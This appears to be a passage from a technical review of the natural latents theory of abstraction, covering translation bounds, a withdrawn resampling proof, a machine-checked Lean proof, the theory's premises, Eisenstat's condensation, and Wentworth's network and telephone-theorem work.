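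The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly about the exact bias, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them, so it leaves most of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The example therefore illustrates how a mediator determines a redund, but it contains no natural latent.

### Two noisy copies of a bit

The bound is much less useful when each observable is noisy. Let Λ be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each flipped independently with probability p. Λ is an exact mediator, and its redundancy error is h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 0.1, this example is the bag of two biased coins from earlier.

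The table gives errors in bits, out of 1 bit in all.

| p | Redundancy error, h(p) | Bound, 2h(p) | Unlucky case, h(2p) | Information the copies share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

At p = 0.01, the bound means Bob's latent determines Alice's bit to within 0.16 bits, so a guess based on his latent is wrong at most 8% of the time. At p = 0.1, the bound allows a guess to be wrong 47% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess made with no information.

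The real errors can be nearly as large as the theorem allows. Suppose that Alice and Bob have identical models, each with a hidden bit behind the two copies, but that their bits are different things in the world. Whenever X1 and X2 disagree, their bits take opposite values. When X1 and X2 agree, each bit occasionally differs from them, but the two never do so at once. Each bit on its own is related to the copies exactly as Λ is, yet the two bits differ with probability 2p. The entropy of Alice's bit given Bob's is then h(2p), the "unlucky case" in the table. When p is small, this is close to the bound, so no proof could improve much on the factor of two in general.

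At p = 0.1, a constant is a better latent than the hidden bit. The constant's only error is the 0.32 bits that the copies share, which is smaller than the hidden bit's error of 0.47 bits. The constant translates perfectly into any model's concepts, but it is useless because it carries no information.

*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* turns this kind of comparison into a general bound. The latent can always be a constant or a copy of one of the observables. The only error of a copy of X1 is H(X1 | X2), the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known. So every pair of observables has a deterministic latent with every error at most the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1). For the noisy bit, copying an observable is better than using a constant until each observable differs from the bit about 6% of the time. Harwood's collaborator Jeremy Gillen searched numerically for the best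 deterministic latents over pairs of variables with varying correlation. The search returned a copy when the correlation was high and a constant when it was low.

So a single piece of evidence that is right 90% of the time is too noisy for the theorem to be useful. Using more evidence per observable fixes this. If each observable consists of eleven such copies instead of one, the redundancy error falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.0015 and the bound falls to 0.003, because the majority of the eleven copies nearly always matches the hidden bit.

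### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The proof of Theorem 1 needs the deterministic condition, that each observable nearly determines the value of the redund. A stochastic natural latent may contain noise that a function of Bob's latent cannot reproduce. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell therefore guaranteed only that Alice's latent would be independent of the observables given Bob's latent, so that Bob could in effect simulate it by adding his own noise. The two steps of the proof above also give this weaker result, with mutual information in place of entropy, but only if Alice's and Bob's latents are connected only through the observables.

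In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, which they later withdrew, that any stochastic natural latent has a deterministic substitute (*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*). A reader offered a good example of such a substitute. A cold room fogs the mirror and gives you goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about your skin from the mirror. Suppose also that once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. The temperature is then roughly a stochastic natural latent, but neither observation reveals its exact value. The deterministic substitute is whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. This works only if mirrors fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

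In the August proof, the substitute had errors about nine times as large as those of the stochastic latent. The proof depended on a step published separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

Resampling means replacing the latent with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given a single observable. In the example, one would look only at the mirror and pick a temperature at random from those that fit. The new temperature depends on the skin only through the mirror, so one of the two redundancy errors becomes exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other would grow to at most nine times the original error.

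Their argument for the factor of nine had three stages:

1. Replace the latent with one that usually shows a blank and only occasionally shows the original value. All the errors shrink by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the claim for very small errors.
2. For very small errors, replace KL divergence with a squared straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Get from the old distribution to the resampled one in three hops, each of length at most √ε. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

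The rest of the proof was a search, starting from the resampled latent, for the best latents that kept the zero error. In any such latent, two values that can occur with the same observation must imply the same probabilities for the other observable. Merging all such values doesn't make the latent worse, and the result is a function of one observable.

Gillen and Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of work on the proof. Stage 2 is valid only if the two distributions are close in ratio. Showing a blank most of the time scales down both distributions' probabilities equally, so their ratios don't change. If one distribution gives an outcome probability 0.2 and the other gives it 0.1, the first is still twice the second after both are scaled down a thousandfold. Gillen and Harwood also produced a distribution for which the resampled error was more than ten times the original. Wentworth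 and Lorell had seen similar cases and attributed them to numerical error. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened the counterexamples until the resampled error could be an arbitrarily large multiple of the original, so the claim fails whatever constant is used.

Partway through checking, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the mistake would invalidate a large part of their theory. It did less damage than they expected, invalidating the argument that anyone with a stochastic natural latent could switch to a deterministic one. Theorems 1 and 2 for deterministic latents don't use resampling, so they were unaffected.

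A partial fix came quickly. In the comments on the resampling post, Wentworth and Lorell proved that if a distribution is forced to satisfy the two redundancy conditions one after the other, the final distribution is no further from the original than the sum of the two separate errors. But they needed to bound its distance from the once-resampled distribution, which this result doesn't do. At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a resampling theorem that measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root is a true distance, so the distance between two distributions can be bounded by adding the distances between intermediate steps. Each error of the resampled latent is then at most five times the original latent's total error. Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout, and a bound in it can't be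 used directly in Theorem 1, which is stated in entropies.

Meanwhile, numerical searches suggested that the original conjecture was true even though its proof was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) compared the total error (mediation plus both redundancy errors) of the best stochastic and best deterministic latents for pairs of binary variables. The deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one, and searches over three-valued variables gave a maximum of about 1.79. They couldn't turn this into a proof. One attempt was to show that the stochastic total is always at least some fixed fraction of Harwood's simple bound. A commenter ruled this out with two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact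 natural latent, so the stochastic total is zero, but the simple bound is k bits.

### The machine-checked proof

Lorell settled the question in August 2026, for pairs of observables with finitely many values. There is a constant C such that, for every such pair, some function g of the observables satisfies

I(X1; X2 | g) + H(g | X1) + H(g | X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) ]

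for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of g as a deterministic natural latent. The bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one.

The new proof replaces the old one instead of repairing it. Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. The compiler accepts the proof, but Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it was too ugly. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and a small amount of extra code adapted Lorell's proof to that version, so it is unlikely that the models proved something subtly different from what Lorell intended. The theorem is almost certainly true, but nobody can yet explain why.

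Lorell's first value of C was 1,771. Contributors to the same project soon reported 698 and then 96. One of them also reported a proof that C must be at least 1.948, higher than the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen's searches had found. Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5.

The size of C matters because a constant latent always has a total error equal to the information the observables share. With C = 96, the theorem improves on a constant only if the total stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of that information. In Carol's coin example, the bias has a stochastic error of half a bit for each batch, 1 bit in total, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. For batches of 1,000, a constant has an error of only 3.9 bits. Each doubling of the batch length adds only half a bit of shared information, so the length would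 have to double about 184 times before the guarantee was better than the constant. With C = 2, the bound would be 2 bits, which is already better than the constant for batches of 1,000.

The theorem also bounds only the total error. A deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one may need far more redundancy error, as the noisy bit at p = 0.1 shows. Suppose a stochastic latent shows the value of X1 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 1% below the 0.32 bits of a constant, and its redundancy errors add up to only 0.007 bits. Any function of the observables with less mediation error than a constant has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of a blank approaches 1. The gap arises because a stochastic latent can copy X1 with a small probability and otherwise be constant,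 whereas a function has to do one or the other.

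## What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The translation theorem applies to two minds, such as a person and an AI, only if they make the same predictions about the observables, divide them into the same parts, and use latents that mediate between those parts. A natural latent must also exist over those observables.

### Agreement about the observables

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already make identical predictions about X1 and X2. This isolates Quine's problem, the hard case in which no experiment can decide between two models because they agree about what will happen. But a person and a much more capable AI will rarely assign the same probabilities to anything complicated, and better predictions are a large part of why anyone would build the AI.

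One reply is that Alice and Bob need to agree only about X1 and X2. Two people with opposite views on economics can still have the same expectations about how the front half of a dog relates to the back half.

The premise is also less strict than it looks. Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for exact agreement, but a lemma in their appendix, which they call Factorization Transfer, makes it possible to allow for some disagreement. If a distribution Q satisfies a condition such as mediation exactly, and P is within δ bits of Q in KL divergence, then P satisfies the same condition to within δ bits. Let P be Alice's distribution over the observables and Q be Bob's. Bob's model also contains a rule that gives the probability of each value of his latent for each combination of observables. Applying that rule to Alice's distribution gives a joint distribution that is still only δ bits away from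 Bob's full model. His latent mediates exactly in his own model, so it mediates to within δ bits in hers. Theorem 1 then gives

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ δ + 2ε_red.

How much this helps depends on what they disagree about. Suppose Alice and Bob watch 2,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. Alice thinks every bias is equally likely, while Bob thinks the likelihood of a bias is proportional to the probability of heads it gives. Then δ is at most 0.44 bits, however many flips they see. If Bob is instead certain that the coin is fair, δ is about 550 bits and grows with every flip. He then has no use for a latent, because he thinks the flips are independent, and the theorem rightly gives Alice no guarantee. So the theorem still helps when Alice and Bob disagree about the likely values of a hidden quantity, but not when one of their models leaves that quantity out.

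### The division into X1 and X2

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates why with two particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and that description loses this redundancy.

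Suppose two particles of equal mass are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability, and each is scattered around that point independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The side they are on is then a nearly perfect natural latent, and their positions share almost exactly 1 bit of information. The same particles can also be described by their centre of mass and the signed distance from one to the other. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the signed distance is independent of it. The average and difference of two independent normal variables with equal spread are also independent of each other, so the new variables share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. Simple arithmetic converts either description into the other, but only the first has a non-constant natural latent.

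Chan, Lang and Jenner also mention that copying a variable or merging several into one can trivially change the answer. If X1 is a photograph and X2 is a backup of the same file, the natural latent is every pixel of the photograph, because the definition does not distinguish a copy from an independent source of evidence.

Wentworth's appeal to locality suggests the reply that any physical observer receives information from particular places at particular times. By that standard, the two positions are a better choice than the centre of mass and the distance, because a detector would have to interact with both particles to record the distance. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, although the proofs don't need this.

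Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that many practical settings may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this extremely speculative and add that nobody has a good theory for extracting the right variables from a system. Locality rules out some strange choices, but it leaves open how large the pieces should be and where their boundaries go, which matters a great deal, as it did for the die rolls. Locality doesn't even clearly favour describing a pair of particles by their two positions, because to an observer far enough away the pair behaves like a single body at its centre of mass. An astronomer working out the path of the Earth and Moon around the Sun, for example, would start with their centre of mass.

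This is the most serious of the four premises because it assumes that different minds already divide part of the world in the same way, which is the kind of agreement the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

### Mediation

Wentworth and Lorell justify the mediation premise by noting that a good generative model should explain whatever its observables have in common. Theorem 1 requires only that Bob's latent mediates and that Alice's is redundant. For example, the colour of the bicycle is redundant over patches of the photograph without mediating between them, but it is still a function of any latent that does mediate. If Alice's latent also mediates, then any redundant latent of Bob's is a function of hers.

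The theorem requires Bob's concept to mediate between parts of a scene, and hardly any single human concept does. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a red bicycle can still learn about one patch from its neighbour. A mediator would have to combine many of Bob's concepts, perhaps everything he knows about the picture. The theorem then guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of this bundle, but not that Bob has any one concept corresponding to hers. For example, Bob could satisfy the premise by memorising every pixel without ever thinking about colour.

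On the other hand, a good predictor's internal state is automatically a mediator. Suppose a network reads X1, compresses it into an internal state M, and predicts X2 from M alone. If its predictions are as good as any that X1 allows, then X1 gives no further information about X2 once M is known, so M mediates between them. Otherwise, the mediation error equals the information about X2 that the network failed to keep. A network that loses 0.3 bits has a bound on translation that is 0.3 bits worse. The premise is therefore reasonable for the whole internal state of a capable system, but not for its individual concepts.

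### Existence

Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist, and they prove nothing about how often one does. The three bits related by XOR, for example, do not have even an approximate natural latent.

The uses they propose allow for this. Two speakers who want to understand each other can look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and attach words to those latents. A physicist can check whether a concept is natural over the phenomena that the current theory predicts correctly. If it is, the concept will be expressible in any later theory that makes the same predictions about those phenomena and fully explains how they are related. These uses would be worthwhile even if natural latents were scarce, but the natural abstraction hypothesis requires most everyday concepts to be natural latents.

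Natural latents are easier to find if we can regroup the observables, as with the blocks of die rolls. But the more freely we can group them, the less reason there is to expect two minds to choose the same grouping. So defending the existence premise by regrouping weakens the premise that both minds divide the observables into the same X1 and X2.

### What has changed since 2023

Even if all four premises hold, several things that people want from the theory don't follow. Chan, Lang and Jenner listed most of them as gaps in 2023.

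Later work has narrowed two of the gaps they named. The first was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply to two finite observables, with an error bound in bits, so they cover a gear seen from a few feet away. The second was that the claims about redundant information and minimal latents had only rough proof sketches. Both conditions now have exact definitions, and the main theorems have short proofs.

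Wentworth had hoped to prove that once an abstraction is known, the remaining details follow an exponential family, a class of mathematically convenient distributions that includes the bell curve. This would have made abstractions much easier to compute with. By early 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

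One of the three later recalled a brief exchange with Wentworth in which they found they didn't disagree much, though he still thought Wentworth's writing about the agenda was "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. The other gaps remain mostly unchanged.

### Determined but not computable

In information theory, one variable determines another if a function from the first to the second exists, even if no one could evaluate it. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the problem with a one-way permutation, an invertible function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. X and f(X) have the maximum possible mutual information, but in practice f(X) is no help in finding X.

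Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of very large prime numbers and Bob's is their product. Each determines the other, so if one is a natural latent, both are, and by the theorem they are relabellings of each other. Alice can translate her concept into Bob's by multiplying. To translate his into hers, Bob would have to factor the product, which no ordinary computer could do for primes this large.

Even if Alice's latent is small, it could be hard to compute from Bob's. Suppose her latent is the colour shared by two cards, a single bit, and Bob stores a detailed photograph of the cards only as the output of a one-way function. His record determines the colour, but extracting it could be as hard as reversing the function.

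Chan, Lang and Jenner present encrypted concepts as an extreme example, and nobody expects ordinary training to produce them. In a milder case, a function from a network's billions of internal numbers to the human concept "honest" may exist but be too complicated for researchers to find with the data they have. People who hope that shared abstractions will make alignment easier have in mind concepts that are recognisably the same and easy to translate, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, frames universality in terms of circuits, the computations inside networks, as well as information. They also mention a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, and thought that the existing results might mostly carry over to it or might need important changes.

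### No theorem about learners

Theorems 1 and 2 do not explain why anyone would acquire a natural latent. If Bob uses X1 itself as his latent, for example, he remembers the first card but has no concept of colour.

Filling the gap would take a selection theorem, Wentworth's term for a result of the form "a system under selection pressure X will develop property Y". Here the pressure might be natural selection or the training of a neural network, and the property would be the use of natural latents. Wentworth has worked on selection theorems separately, but Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of none for the Universality Hypothesis in 2023. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered only their intuition about narrow channels and unreliable inputs, and noted that the question wasn't their main focus.

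A selection theorem would have to exclude natural latents that no real learner could find. For example, suppose two spies encrypt the same message with their headquarters' public key, each adding fresh random padding, and an eavesdropper records both transmissions. The message is an exact natural latent over the two recordings, because each recording determines it and the recordings are independent given the message. Without the private key, the eavesdropper can't recover the message or, if the encryption is good, even tell that the recordings have anything in common. An ideal Bayesian would find the latent, because it would know the joint distribution and have unlimited computing power.

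One reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* wanted the programme to engage with learning theory, because the claim that all minds learn the same abstractions raises the question of which abstractions a learner can acquire with limited data and computation. The reviewer also mentioned an informal conjecture that agents with access to similar information end up with similar beliefs about the world. If true, it would support the premise about shared predictions, but the reviewer pointed out that it wouldn't show that the agents' beliefs have the same internal structure.

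### How many natural latents there are

The Universality Hypothesis also includes the claim that abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A common worry is that there are far too many natural latents for this claim to mean much. For example, a collection of 30 dogs shares the general facts about dogs, but the members of any group within it, such as the grey dogs with three legs, share those facts plus whatever else they have in common. Thirty dogs form over a billion groups. No mind could learn a latent for every group, and the theory has no rule for which to keep.

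Part of this worry is unfounded. If the general facts about dogs are an exact natural latent over the whole collection, they are also a natural latent over every group of two or more dogs, because each dog still reveals them and the dogs in the group are still independent given them. Natural latents over the same observables are relabellings of one another, so all of those billion groups have the same natural latent, up to relabelling. Selecting only grey dogs doesn't make greyness part of the latent, because greyness is then fixed and has zero entropy.

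But real dogs come in breeds and litters. Two puppies from the same litter have more in common than the general facts about dogs, so those facts don't mediate exactly over any collection that includes both. The worry therefore remains in the form of a separate latent for every litter, breed, family, neighbourhood and shared diet.

The usual reply is that some latents hold over much larger parts of the world than others. Every cat on Earth shows the common features of cats, while the genome of one particular cat is repeated only in that cat's cells. A randomly chosen agent is much more likely to need the common features than the genome. Someone who lives with the cat has special information that overrides this presumption, and will learn about that cat too.

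This gives a rough ordering, but it's not clear that the ordering is right. To a mouse, the features that all cats share may matter less than the habits of the kitchen cat it repeatedly has to avoid. What an agent needs to know depends on what can hurt or help it, and the size of the region where a latent holds is only a proxy for that.

Even a single natural latent need not divide into recognisable parts. For the gear with rotational speed ω and temperature T, the pair (ω, T) is approximately a natural latent over patches of the gear. So is the pair (ωT, ω/T), since each pair can be calculated from the other. Alice might think in speeds and temperatures while Bob thinks in products and ratios, and the theorem would treat their latents as identical. Chan, Lang and Jenner observed in 2023 that the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, without distinguishing separate abstractions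 within it. This is still true of the definition of a natural latent.

The theorem also leaves open the size of a natural latent. The photograph and its backup have a natural latent with as many bits as the photograph. Wentworth once described the claim that distant information fits into a low-dimensional summary as "now basically proven", with the dimension still to be addressed. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the low dimension was the substance of the claim. They agreed that our universe has such summaries, but regarded this as a fact about the universe that has to be supported by observation.

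### Condensation

One way to separate the gear's speed from its temperature is to check which other things share each. A second gear that meshes with it shares its speed, up to a fixed ratio, but may be at quite a different temperature. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is built on this idea of sorting information by which things share it. Like natural latents, it is meant to establish when two minds will explain the same data with the same hidden variables, but it deals with a whole system of latents, while Wentworth and Lorell deal with one.

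*Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains it with an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks tagged with the questions they help answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The sole aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Ordinary data compression would put everything into a single dense notebook, which is the shortest way to store all the answers, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer even one question.

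In the probabilistic version, the questions are random variables X1, …, Xn, which Eisenstat calls givens. The notebooks are latents, one for each set S of givens, although most of them are usually empty. It must be possible to work out each given exactly from the latents tagged with it. The cost of a set of questions A is

cost(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents with larger tag sets that contain S),

where the sum runs over every S that has a member in common with A. The conditioning is there because whoever fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too, so the specialised notebook need not repeat them. The cost can never be less than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the cost equals this minimum for every set of questions.

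The two cards of matching colour show how it works. The table gives the cost in bits of several ways to arrange the notebooks.

| What the notebooks hold | First card only | Second card only | Both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each card in its own notebook | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Both cards in one notebook | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| A shared notebook with the first card's suit, and one for the rest of each card | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
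| A shared notebook with the colour, and one for the rest of each card | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |

Only the arrangement with the colour is perfect. With two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent exists, and the shared notebook then holds that latent. If the shared notebook holds an approximate natural latent and each observable is in its own notebook, every cost is within ε_med + ε_red of the minimum.

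With more givens, condensation can describe structure that a single natural latent misses. A notebook tagged with all 30 dogs would hold the general facts, a notebook tagged with the six spaniels would hold the facts specific to spaniels, and each dog would have a notebook for facts about that dog alone. The billion possible groups of dogs are not a problem, because a group that shares nothing extra gets an empty notebook.

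Eisenstat's main theorem is about uniqueness. If two perfect condensations have the same givens, then for any set S, the latents for S and all larger sets containing S in one condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. In the spaniel example, the two modellers must agree on the general facts and the spaniel facts taken together. The result that any two natural latents are relabellings of each other is the special case in which one latent carries all the shared information. Eisenstat also proves an approximate version, which allows some of the information to be held in neighbouring latents.

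### Which premises condensation keeps

The theory still assumes that both modellers start from the same variables, and relies on this assumption even more heavily. *Condensation* suggests thinking of the givens as questions that someone already cares about, partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The theorem does not cover two agents with different questions. The two-particle example shows the same problem as before. If the givens are the positions, the shared notebook contains the side, but if they are the centre of mass and the distance, it is empty.

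The probabilistic version of the theorem still assumes that agents agree on probabilities. An algorithmic version starts from particular strings of data and uses program length instead of entropy. Agents then need to share the data and, up to a constant, a programming language, but not a probability distribution.

Condensation replaces mediation with the stronger requirement that both modellers organise their information efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers a Bob who explains the matching cards by the suit of the first card. The exact condensation theorem doesn't, because his arrangement wastes one bit whenever someone asks only about the second card. But when both modellers are efficient, the condensation theorem matches many latents at once, in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is the safer guarantee for a person trying to understand an AI that may be organised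 badly or strangely.

The existence premise becomes easier to satisfy, but it is still needed. In a perfect condensation of three variables, the entropy of the notebook that all three share must equal the sum of the single entropies, minus the pairwise entropies, plus the entropy of all three together. For the XOR bits this is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, and entropy can't be negative, so they have no perfect condensation. The same sum shows that in any condensation of those bits, at least one set of questions takes at least a quarter of a bit more than the minimum to answer.

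Eisenstat, in *Research directions in condensation*, has since proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation. It requires a latent to be recoverable from any sufficiently large group of the givens it contributes to, rather than from each one alone. His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different dice. One sum reveals little about the bias of either die, but enough sums reveal both biases. If two such condensations of the same givens each have well-separated latents, meaning that no two latents within a condensation contribute to nearly the same givens, their latents should match one to one. He gives the argument informally, says there isn't yet a good reference for the definition, and calls his example a bit artificial.

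Without good separation the matching gets looser, which bears on whether abstractions are discrete. In a random walk, for example, a counter starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. A modeller can summarise 1,000 steps by recording the position at one intermediate time, then at one time within each half, and so on down a tree. The stretches on either side of a recorded position are independent given that position, so any choice of times works. But if one modeller starts with step 500 and the other with step 520, their top latents differ. The position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy, and knowing the position at step 520 reduces this to about 3.2 bits. Each of the first modeller's latents is roughly a function of a handful of the second modeller's latents lower in the tree, but doesn't correspond to any single one of them.

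Eisenstat expects the same problem wherever structure exists at every scale with no gaps. He mentions magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, where large domains contain smaller islands of the same shape, and a tree whose branches are not much smaller than the tree. Chan, Lang and Jenner asked in 2023 whether levels of abstraction are clearly separable or blend together. For the random walk, at least, they blend together, and the two minds agree only in the weaker sense that each concept in one translates into a few concepts in the other.

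Condensation also does not address the problems about computation and learning. The clerks follow any instructions instantly, so a notebook in cipher is no worse than a readable one. Nobody has shown that training or evolution minimises how much the clerks must fetch. *Condensation* also calls the rules of the information desk somewhat artificial, because the results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. If the clerks could use a clever index to choose what to fetch, the best arrangement would be a separate compressed answer for each possible request, and the shared notebooks would disappear. Penalising storage as well as retrieval might bring them back, but nobody has worked out that version.

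Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective. According to the review, he wants something closer to agreement between agents, without a single correct way to represent the world. His mathematics doesn't yet reflect that difference, because it also gives conditions under which one set of latents is the right one.

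## Direct tests of the hypothesis since 2021

Wentworth developed most of his early theory to make experiments on the natural abstraction hypothesis possible. When he announced the project in April 2021, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, he planned a different kind of experiment for each of his three claims:

- Abstractability: run a detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, and check whether the information that matters far away fits into a small summary.
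- Human-compatibility: check whether people would recognise that summary as one of their own concepts.
- Convergence: train a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, and look for them inside it.

The results would suggest theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions, and further experiments would probe the cases the theorems didn't cover. Wentworth hoped to build what he called an abstraction thermometer, a tool that takes any system and returns its abstractions in a standard format. The final test would be to apply the tool to the real world and check whether the abstractions it returned included trees and cars.

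This plan would have tested the hypothesis, because the thermometer might have found nothing that people recognise. But one reviewer complained that Wentworth hadn't specified what would count as success or failure. If the thermometer found trees, cars and many unfamiliar things, the hypothesis would survive, because it allows for abstractions that nobody has needed yet. Only missing human concepts would count against it, and people don't all have the same concepts. Some traditional Pacific navigators, for example, track a voyage by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. If the thermometer didn't find the navigators' concept, the thermometer might be faulty, or the concept might not be natural.

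### Why direct computation fails

Two states of a region X have the same summary if they imply the same probabilities for a distant region Y. The direct way to find the summary is to compute the probabilities that each state of X implies for Y, then group the states that match. This requires summing over all possible states of everything between X and Y. The problem is #P-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, where even finding one solution can be infeasible.

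Writing down the answer is also a problem. Wentworth's example is a chair made of small patches of wood. Suppose two chunks of the chair each have 100 patches, and each patch has ten possible states. Then each chunk has 10¹⁰⁰ states, and each state of the first chunk needs its own list of 10¹⁰⁰ probabilities for the second.

A thermometer would therefore need a way to find summaries without computing the enormous sum, and a compact way to write down the probabilities given the summary. Wentworth's theoretical work in 2021 and 2022 was largely a search for these two methods.

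### A network of 50,000 variables

He began with the simplest case, with linear relationships and normally distributed noise. He scattered 50,000 points on a plane, joined nearby points into triangles, and made each point a variable equal to a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus independent noise. Points far apart on the plane are therefore connected only through many others, as distant things are in physical space.

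He then picked three distant regions of about 110 variables each. In a linear-Gaussian system, everything that two regions share shows up in their covariance matrix, which lists how each variable in one region varies with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels. Each channel pairs a weighted sum of the variables in the first region with a weighted sum of those in the second, and its singular value measures how strongly the two sums vary together. A summary of what two regions share needs one number for each channel with a nonzero singular value.

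The table gives the size of the leading channels relative to the largest in each pair. Wentworth didn't trust ratios much below 10⁻⁸, because rounding errors are about that large.

| Channel | Regions 1 and 2 | Regions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

About three numbers therefore summarise everything in region 1 that is relevant to either of the other regions. The two comparisons also nearly agree on two of the three numbers, with correlations of about 0.996. The summary is much smaller than the region's boundary, through which all influence must pass. When Wentworth enlarged the region, the boundary grew but the summary stayed the same size.

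He also tried a network whose links ignore distance, so that any two variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries then needed 10 or 12 numbers, and different distant regions only sometimes agreed on them. This supports his idea that abstraction depends on locality and shows that the experiment could have given worse results.

The result is still weak evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth built the network to be local and noisy, and he had expected the outcome for months. The experiment couldn't test human-compatibility because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network. It also didn't involve any learner.

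Singular values also don't measure information. A channel with a covariance of 0.19 carries 1.7 bits if each of its two sums has a variance of 0.2, because their correlation is then 0.95, but it carries almost nothing if each sum has a variance of 1,000. Discarding channels with small singular values therefore doesn't guarantee a small approximation error, which is measured in bits. Dividing by the variances would fix this.

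Wentworth suggested that readers try a more physical version, in which they would simulate some realistic objects, work out how each final position and speed responds to a small nudge at the start, and decompose the resulting matrix in the same way. If the hypothesis were right, each channel should roughly correspond to a recognisable object. A reader built this for hundreds of particles in two dimensions and ran it for more than 1,000 steps. The singular values grew very large even when the objects looked stable, probably because the microscopic motion was chaotic. A linear approximation breaks down in a chaotic system because the effects of small nudges don't stay small. The linear approach did not work out as a general way to compute abstractions.

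### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* treats any influence that travels a long way as a game of telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer is a message that depends only on the one before it.

Let M1, M2, M3 and so on be the messages, and suppose M2 contains a finite amount of information about M1. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who has heard only message n would assign to the possible values of M1. The theorem has two parts:

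- fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information in Mₙ about M1.
- As n grows, fₙ(Mₙ) settles down to a fixed limit, so that fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) become approximately equal.

The first part is almost true by definition, because the best beliefs one can form from a message already use everything relevant in it. The second part follows from the fact that a chain can lose information about its start but never regain it. I(M1; Mₙ) therefore falls, or stays the same, at every step. It can't go below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Because each message depends only on the one before, the loss at each step is

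I(M1; Mₙ) − I(M1; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M1; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

When this is close to zero, someone who has heard message n + 1 would learn almost nothing more about M1 from message n. Someone who has heard message n never learns anything more about M1 from message n + 1. So both must have nearly the same beliefs about M1 as someone who heard both messages, and therefore as each other.

If no information is lost at some step, the two sets of beliefs are exactly equal. This equality is a deterministic constraint, like the one behind an exact natural latent. For a box of gas, the layers are snapshots at successive times, and the matching features are the conserved quantities.

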